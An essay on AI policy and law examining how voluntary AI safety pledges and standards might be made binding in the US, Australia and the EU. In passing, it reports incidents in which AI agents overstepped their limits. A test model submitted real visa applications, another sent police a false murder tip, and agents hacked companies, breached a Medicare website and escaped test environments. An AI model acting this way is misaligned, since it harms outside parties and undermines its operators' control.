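Pledges can matter even without penalties, because customers, employees and journalists can hold a broken promise against a company. This is easier when the promise is precise. The December deadlines are more precise than most of the 2023 commitments. The ten Dumfries House Principles, which several of the same companies signed in Britain in December 2026, are too broad to give critics much to point to when a company falls short. The Accord's signatories could easily improve on their deadlines by publishing each auditor's name,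 what the auditor was allowed to examine and a summary of the findings. The auditor currently reports to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor found.

Supporters also hope that pledges will lead to laws. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and its text leaves room for Congress to turn the four layers into legal requirements. This could happen, since a law is easier to pass when large companies already claim to do what it requires. But the Biden administration also called its pledges a first step towards binding rules, and three years later Congress had passed no such law and the next administration was collecting signatures for another set of pledges. Pledges may just as easily delay legislation if companies can point to them whenever someone proposes a law.

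## Can a government make a standard obligatory without passing a law?

Officials sometimes announce that a standard is compulsory when the legislature has not acted. On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies that reporting and repairing incidents like the 20 visa applications from an Anthropic test model was "not optional". The task force has no power to create such a duty, but the officials who run it have powers in their other jobs, including over investigations and purchases, so a company may find it hard to refuse.

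### What the task force demanded

Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It sent one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October.

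Curi and colleagues published the task force's statement in full. In it, the task force makes four main demands of AI companies but leaves much of each unspecified.

| Demand | What the task force did not specify |
|---|---|
| Disclose incidents involving their models immediately | What counts as an incident, which office to tell, and when the clock starts |
| Take "swift, decisive action" to remedy all harm | Who decides how much harm there was |
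| Put safeguards in place so that the incident does not happen again | Which safeguards would be enough |
| Cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement | Whether a company may insist on a subpoena or warrant first |

Another of Anthropic's incidents shows why the starting point matters. In July one of its models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The company was perhaps a week or two late if "immediately" is counted from the discovery, but more than two months late if it is counted from the tip. The police complained about the time it took to detect and report the incident.

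The task force named no penalty, writing only that delay and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It relied on the federal government's "fundamental responsibility" to protect its systems and the American people, and on a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier developers, presumably the Accord, instead of a statute. Neither is a good basis for a general duty. Being responsible for protecting people doesn't by itself give the government the power to impose duties on companies, just as police responsible for preventing burglary can't order every household to buy an alarm. Only six companies signed the Accord, and its four layers of controls and audits do not include reporting incidents to the government.

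### Is there a reporting system yet?

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the task force's demand "a rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force held its first official meeting six days after the statement. The charter it adopted there started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary and one of the task force's leaders, took on the job of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

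The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies treat cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving as a different kind of problem. The visa applications look like a control incident under this definition. The agencies also ask companies to report near-misses, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and find the root cause before restarting a system.

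The administration's guidance is voluntary, but it defines what companies should report. This makes it much more useful to an engineer than the task force's statement, which calls reporting compulsory but has no definitions.

Companies also have a reason to keep their reports short. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could help someone who wants to sue or prosecute it. On 12 November, the task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters' account, describes a discussion of possible approaches but mentions no adopted rule or new legal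 protection.

*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent, goes further and reports that the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that disclose incidents. Even if that is right, agencies can only promise to hold back their own enforcement, and they can't stop a hospital, for example, from suing over a hacked database.

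The task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, but *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) lists no reporting system among the meeting's results.

### Where an agency gets its power

In the United States, a federal agency can impose duties on the public only if Congress has given it the power to do so. In a 1986 case about telephone regulation, the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it. A president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the Korean War effort needed steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president or agency does not gain the power to impose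 a duty by calling it a "national security obligation."

Even a broad statute may not give an agency the power to make a standard obligatory. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. A rule for the whole AI industry might well raise such a question. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the court's decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

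An agency that does have the power can make a *legislative rule*, which binds people much as a statute does. It normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final decision. Anyone the rule harms can then challenge it in court. In 2022, for example, Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber attacks within 72 hours. CISA's proposal, published two years later, ran to more than 400 pages, partly because it had to define who must report and what counts as a serious attack.

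A *policy statement* is much quicker to issue. An agency uses one to tell the public how it intends to use powers it already has, and it need not ask for comments first. But ignoring the statement does not in itself break the law. Suppose the FTC announced that it would treat hiding an AI incident from customers for more than a month as deceptive. If a company then said nothing for six weeks, the FTC would still have to prove that the silence was deceptive under the FTC Act.

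Judges look at how an agency uses a document, whatever the agency calls it. In 2000 a federal appeals court set aside Environmental Protection Agency guidance on monitoring air pollution because the agency had treated it as binding without following the procedure for making a rule.

A court would be very unlikely to treat the task force's statement as law, even though it reads like a legislative rule in telling a whole industry what it "must" do. The task force has no statutory authority, and it invited no comments. Stan reported that it also has no budget or formal place in government, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. At most, the statement is a policy statement from a body with no enforcement powers.

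Several members of Congress have proposed duties with more legal force. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments, which years-old cyber security standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds instead pressed the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The administration could impose those requirements on the models it buys, but it would probably need Congress to impose them on other models.

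### How officials make a request hard to refuse

The simplest method is to put the standard in a government contract. Congress has already authorised agencies to buy things, so they can require a safety test or an incident report as a condition of sale without a new law on AI. In May 2026 the White House's cyber office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June Trump signed a memorandum barring commercial vendors from disabling AI systems that the armed forces depend on (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*).

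Courts limit how far a president can use contracts to regulate companies. In 2021 President Biden relied on a 1949 law about efficient procurement to require federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. A federal appeals court held the following year that he had probably exceeded his powers under that law. The same objection should not apply to a clause requiring a supplier to report incidents with the agents it sells to the government, but a clause covering every experiment in the supplier's research laboratory would be easier to challenge. Neither clause would bind a developer that sells nothing to the government.

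Prosecutors can also threaten to use existing criminal law, but it fits these incidents badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires them to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that when an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify anyone who did this. Anthropic's staff meant the model to use a practice form, and the real form was open to the public. Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that learned what its agent was doing and left it running. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

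A company can get into more trouble for hiding an incident than for the incident itself. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 and kept the theft from the FTC, which was already investigating Uber's security. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing that investigation. A similar case could arise today without any general duty to report AI incidents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests models, over agents that escaped from their test environments. The FTC can demand documents and written answers, and a court can enforce its demands. Anthropic may therefore have to give the FTC details of an incident that the task force could not have made it reveal.

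Finally, officials can embarrass a company. This works best when the company is about to sell shares to the public or hopes for government business, and it depends on somebody finding out what the company did. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment.

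### Early access to new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Formally, a developer could decline the review and release its model anyway.

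Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Americans lost access too, possibly because a company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

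Export controls are a powerful tool because Congress has delegated the power to impose them. Under a 2018 law the Commerce Department can require a licence for exporting particular technologies, and a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress also exempted these decisions from the usual requirement to invite public comment and the usual route for challenging an agency in court. A company could argue that letting a foreigner put questions to a model is not an export, since the weights stay on the company's own servers. But to test that argument it would have to keep the model off the market during the case or risk prosecution.

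In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. He cites the Anthropic episode and OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market will hesitate to decline a "voluntary" review. The administration has not published the framework it uses, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework.

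Others consider the order weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it creates the framework for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes a similar view in its title. On this reading, the export controls were a separate measure that targeted one company and ended within three weeks, whereas a licensing system would forbid every developer to release a covered model without permission. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the government was still negotiating with companies in July over voluntary benchmarks and release timelines, which it would hardly need to do if it could refuse a licence.

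The order's critics are right about the law, since no general rule requires permission. Conner is probably right about how the largest American developers will behave, at least while they remember what happened in June. These developers may be worse off than under a licensing law, which would normally set out the criteria, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes this comparison with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records constrains officials. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, likewise objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late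 June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may criticise a company, urge it to change and enforce laws it has broken, but they may not use the threat of legal action to punish or suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York, urged them to consider cutting ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she also privately told Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easier on its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment.

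To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. Some of these factors fit the task force fairly well, since it told Anthropic that failures would "not be tolerated" while one of its leaders had the company under investigation. But the task force did not try to suppress speech. A demand to report and repair an accident mostly concerns conduct, although an order to publish something can raise separate First Amendment problems. *Vullo* would help Anthropic more if officials threatened its contracts because they disliked its models' answers on politics or because its executives had criticised the president.

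It may also come too late to help. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A company that gives in to an unlawful threat might wait years for a ruling and still receive no damages.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a government inbox for general public enquiries. The government learned of the breach in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

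Public pressure had some effect. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its internal investigation. But the apology doesn't oblige Google or Anthropic to do anything, and it may not oblige OpenAI to act faster next time.

Australian ministers, like the White House, can't create a general duty by announcement. In 1610 English judges told King James I that he could not create new offences by proclamation, and Australia inherited that principle. Australia's existing privacy law also doesn't suit this incident well, because it generally requires the organisation that held the data to report a serious breach. Here that was the Australian government, which was the victim and did not know about the breach. A law for incidents like this would have to put the duty on the developer whose agent broke in, even if that developer is overseas. Albanese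 can get a bill through Parliament more easily than an American president can usually get one through Congress, because his party has a majority in the lower house, but he would still need votes from other parties in the Senate.

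## Could an industry body make its own standards binding?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, writes a large rulebook that American stockbrokers have to obey, and it can put a broker out of business. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a similar body for AI, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The three companies have a fairly clear idea of what standards the body would write, but it is much less clear what would make anyone follow them.

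### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called on the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would choose benchmarks, and any developer whose model scored high enough on them would count as a "Frontier Lab". Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

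Frontier labs would give the body each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its own safeguards. It would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. The labs would help to design the tests at first, but Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

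Taking part would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it came from or whether its weights were open. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

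### How the government dropped out

The Trump administration was interested at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that, within a week of the essay, the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet top models with input from industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also have supervised the new body.

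That version stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg also advised Trump against the idea in person. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

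By 24 September they had decided to go ahead without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would set standards for outside testing before release, for reporting incidents and for the qualifications of auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to honour their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, which the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) already does. Some members thought the centre lacked the resources for the job.

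The group had not chosen anyone to run it either. The names under discussion for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, who was an AI adviser in Trump's White House until June, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

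Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers are also undecided. The government may at least tolerate SAFA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted in October that the Super Intelligence Force would give the companies an "implicit green light". Jay Clayton, one of the task force's leaders, oversaw FINRA as SEC chair.

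### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, and it works in four steps:

1. A firm that trades shares for the public must register with the SEC. The Act then requires most such firms to join a registered association of brokers, and for ordinary brokers FINRA is the only one.
2. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it, takes comments and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.
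3. FINRA examines its members and can demand their records and question their staff. Refusing to answer is itself an offence under its rules.
4. If a member breaks a rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

An industry body's power to make its own standards binding depends on compulsory membership. Suppose FINRA fines a firm $1 million for charging customers hidden fees. If the firm could resign and carry on trading, it would have little reason to pay. Because it must be a member to trade, it has to either pay or close, and paying is nearly always cheaper.

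| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to take part? | Yes, most brokers | Not at first. Later, a frontier model would have to pass before release in the US | No |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | Some form of federal oversight | Nobody outside the body |
| What can happen to a company that breaks them? | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Later, a ban on deploying the model in the US | Undecided |

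SAFA therefore has none of the legal powers that make FINRA's rules binding, but its members could agree by contract to submit their models for testing and to pay a fine if they released one that had failed. A court would probably enforce such a contract if it was clear and otherwise lawful. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and a member that expected to fail could leave unless the contract required long notice or a large deposit.

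Other businesses can make a private standard hard to avoid. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in the 1890s, and its standards gained force because insurers and shops came to insist on them and building codes came to require them. If hospitals and banks bought only AI models that SAFA had approved, a developer would need its approval to sell to them.

Congress can also make a voluntary body's standards binding. American electricity companies founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a huge blackout, and for decades it had no legal power to enforce its standards. In 2003 another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A 2005 law then allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve NERC's standards and make them compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day.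 This law suggests that Congress could choose a supervisor other than the SEC for AI. It also suggests that Fortune (2026) was too narrow in reporting that only the SEC, among federal agencies, has a clear legal mandate to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. INPO has no statutory power to punish anyone, so it is a closer match for SAFA than FINRA is.

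Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes engineers and managers from other operators. They watch the staff at work, question them and compare what they find with INPO's standards of excellence, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports from the public but shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant knows that his peers have seen its rating.

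They have good reason to care. Under federal law, if an accident at any nuclear plant causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each of its reactors. A bad accident could also turn the public against all nuclear power. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs an operator money even without an accident.

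The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands behind all this and can close a plant. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing report, and its two top executives soon left. The episode suggests that peers can put strong pressure on a company once a regulator has acted, but may struggle to do so alone.

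Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the commission also tightened its rules and operators gained experience during the same period.

AI developers have something like the nuclear industry's shared reputation, since one company's rogue agents make people distrust the others. But they have no shared insurance, so if a Google agent damages a hospital's records, Anthropic pays nothing. The United States also has no AI regulator with a general power to shut down a dangerous model.

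Peer review would also be harder for AI companies, because they compete with each other. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. In 1979 most electricity companies had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning how to take its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks with Google's next model would learn a great deal that Google would rather keep secret.

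### When cooperation breaks competition law

The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Breaking it can be a crime, and companies that lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. Competitors may still write standards together, because standards often help customers, but courts look at the process they use.

In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association that published the leading American electrical code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld its right to damages. SAFA would run a similar risk if its members, without a good safety reason, chose a test that their own models passed easily and an open-weight competitor's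 model could not pass. It could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, letting outsiders vote and hearing appeals. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards body has to pay if it has open procedures and has notified the government of its work, but doesn't protect the companies that take part.

An agreement to slow down would be much riskier. Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026, and Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Each company can slow down on its own. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train larger models for six months, they would be agreeing to withhold better products from their customers. The government has challenged an agreement about research before. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing.

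The AI companies would answer that they were protecting the public, whereas the carmakers had allegedly been doing the opposite. That might persuade prosecutors not to bring a case, but it is a weak defence in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more lenient towards a short pause to fix a specific danger than towards a general slowdown, but the companies would be taking a large legal risk.

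Government supervision can remove the antitrust problem. Stock exchanges once fixed the commissions that brokers charged, which would normally be illegal price-fixing. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply, because Congress had put those commissions under the SEC's supervision. Congress could give an AI body a similar exemption. The president may also have a narrower tool in the Defense Production Act. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A company that joined a slowdown in AI development only because officials encouraged it would not have this protection.

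Antitrust law also limits how far the industry can go on its own to make membership compulsory. If the big cloud companies refused to rent computing power to developers outside SAFA, few developers could stay out, but the refusal could be an illegal boycott.

### How much power a private body may have

If Congress gave a private industry body legal power over others, the Constitution would require the government to keep control of how the body used it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected in particular to giving some companies power over their competitors. Four years later, it accepted a new coal law that let producers propose prices but left the decision to a government commission.

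Courts have recently disagreed over how much control a government agency must have over a private body that writes and enforces binding rules. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power to write and enforce rules on doping and safety in horse racing. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC, which was supposed to oversee the authority, could not change rules it thought unwise. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rule-making powers but rejected its enforcement powers, because it could investigate, search and penalise people before the FTC had any say in their cases. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law.

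In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's 2024 decision and told that court to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided three days earlier. In that case the justices allowed a private company to help run a fund for telephone and internet services because the company only advised the Federal Communications Commission, which made the decisions.

FINRA faced a similar challenge when it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah firm it accused of taking customers' money through unjustified fees. It used a fast procedure that would have closed the firm before the SEC could review the case. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision, but let the rest of the disciplinary case continue.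 In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

SAFA as now planned would not raise this problem, because the government would be giving it nothing, but the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan would. Its drafters would be safest if a federal agency approved the tests and reviewed a failed result before it became final. Electricity law has a similar rule, under which a fine from NERC can't take effect until the commission has had at least a month to review it.

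Review takes time, and delay matters more when the decision is about releasing an AI model than when it is about a fine. If a developer may release its model while it appeals, a dangerous model could reach millions of people in the meantime. If it must wait, it could lose weeks of sales because of a mistaken result from a body that its competitors fund. Congress could have the private body only run the tests and report on them, and leave the first decision to the agency. That would be easier to defend in court, but the agency would need enough experts to judge the reports, and a shortage of government experts is one of the main reasons for using a private body.

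### Would the biggest companies write rules for themselves?

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors setting them. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, similarly worries in *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (2026) that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. He would allow a self-regulatory body only as one part of a wider set of public rules.

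Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses Gomez's objection, because a startup with a modest model would not have to submit anything. But the body would choose the benchmarks that determine who is exempt, and could lower the threshold for review as small companies caught up. A 30-day review is also a greater burden for a company with one product than for Google. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments, according to 李, although its standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. They could then face rules they had no part in writing.

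FINRA deals with the risk of capture by giving its board more public members than industry members. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would let AI companies fund shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders should pay the people who define what "safe" means. This is a good idea for any version of the body, and SAFA's founders could adopt it without waiting for Congress if they could find a neutral funder.

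A body with few members would also find it harder to expel one. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on its income. If SAFA expelled one of its three founders, it might lose a third of its budget and much of its authority. Nguyen suggests adding members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups, who could complain publicly or to a government overseer if the developers ignored them. These members would make it harder to hide a weak standard, but they couldn't force a developer to stay.

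Another argument for a private body is that it would be independent of the White House. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. Concern about White House control is reasonable, given the reported plan to move senior officials there from the Commerce Department's testing centre. But independence from the president is of limited use if the body depends on the companies instead.

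No private body can discipline a company that never joined. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules partly for this reason and partly because he doesn't trust technology leaders to honour voluntary ones. Supporters can reply that having three of the leading developers take part is better than having none, and that working standards would give Congress something to make into law, as NERC's did. But Congress didn't pass that law until 37 years after NERC was founded, following a second major blackout. Even the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan would cover only models deployed in the United States, and a foreign developer could still publish its model's weights online for anyone to download.

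### Licensing the engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes putting the duty on people instead of companies. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence, as doctors do. Engineers would have to complete training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical standards written by their profession. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

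Sharma argues that harmful AI often results when engineers don't know how to build better systems or their employers tell them not to. Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools built to help hospitals with Covid-19, some within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them. If a manager wanted to sell such a tool, a licensed engineer could object that she would lose her licence, and the manager could not easily find a licensed replacement who didn't face the same risk.

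This would make the standards binding, because the law would require the licence, as it requires FINRA membership. It would also raise some of the same legal problems. States usually run professional licensing through boards of practitioners. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, drove cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board could be liable for this under antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

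Software engineers have shown little interest in licences. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most states did not require employed software engineers to have a licence, so few had a reason to sit the exam. A compulsory licence would give them one, but hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and a disciplinary panel would often struggle to decide whose mistake had made it dangerous.

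## How does European Union law give voluntary standards legal force?

The European Union (EU) lets private bodies write standards that carry legal weight, without giving those bodies power over anyone. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, dates this "New Approach" to 1985. Since then, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

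EU law requires, for example, that the parts of a toy for children under three be too large to swallow or inhale. The law gives no measurements, but a European standard describes a small cylinder, and a part that fits inside it fails. A toymaker may ignore the standard and prove some other way that its parts are safe. If it follows the standard, it benefits from what lawyers call a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to presume that the toy meets the requirement unless they can show otherwise.

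The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the same method to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Most high-risk systems are either tools for sensitive tasks, such as hiring, marking exams and policing, or safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task.

### From a request to a presumption

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page reproduces the Act's main rule on standards. In practice, a company gains the presumption in five steps:

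1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for standards that cover the Act's requirements.
2. The bodies write the standards and publish them.
3. The Commission checks each one against the Act.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.
5. A company follows the standard, and authorities must then presume that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers.

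A standard gives no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the *Official Journal*, even if companies can already buy a copy. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a company that follows a standard on training data must still show separately that people can oversee its system.

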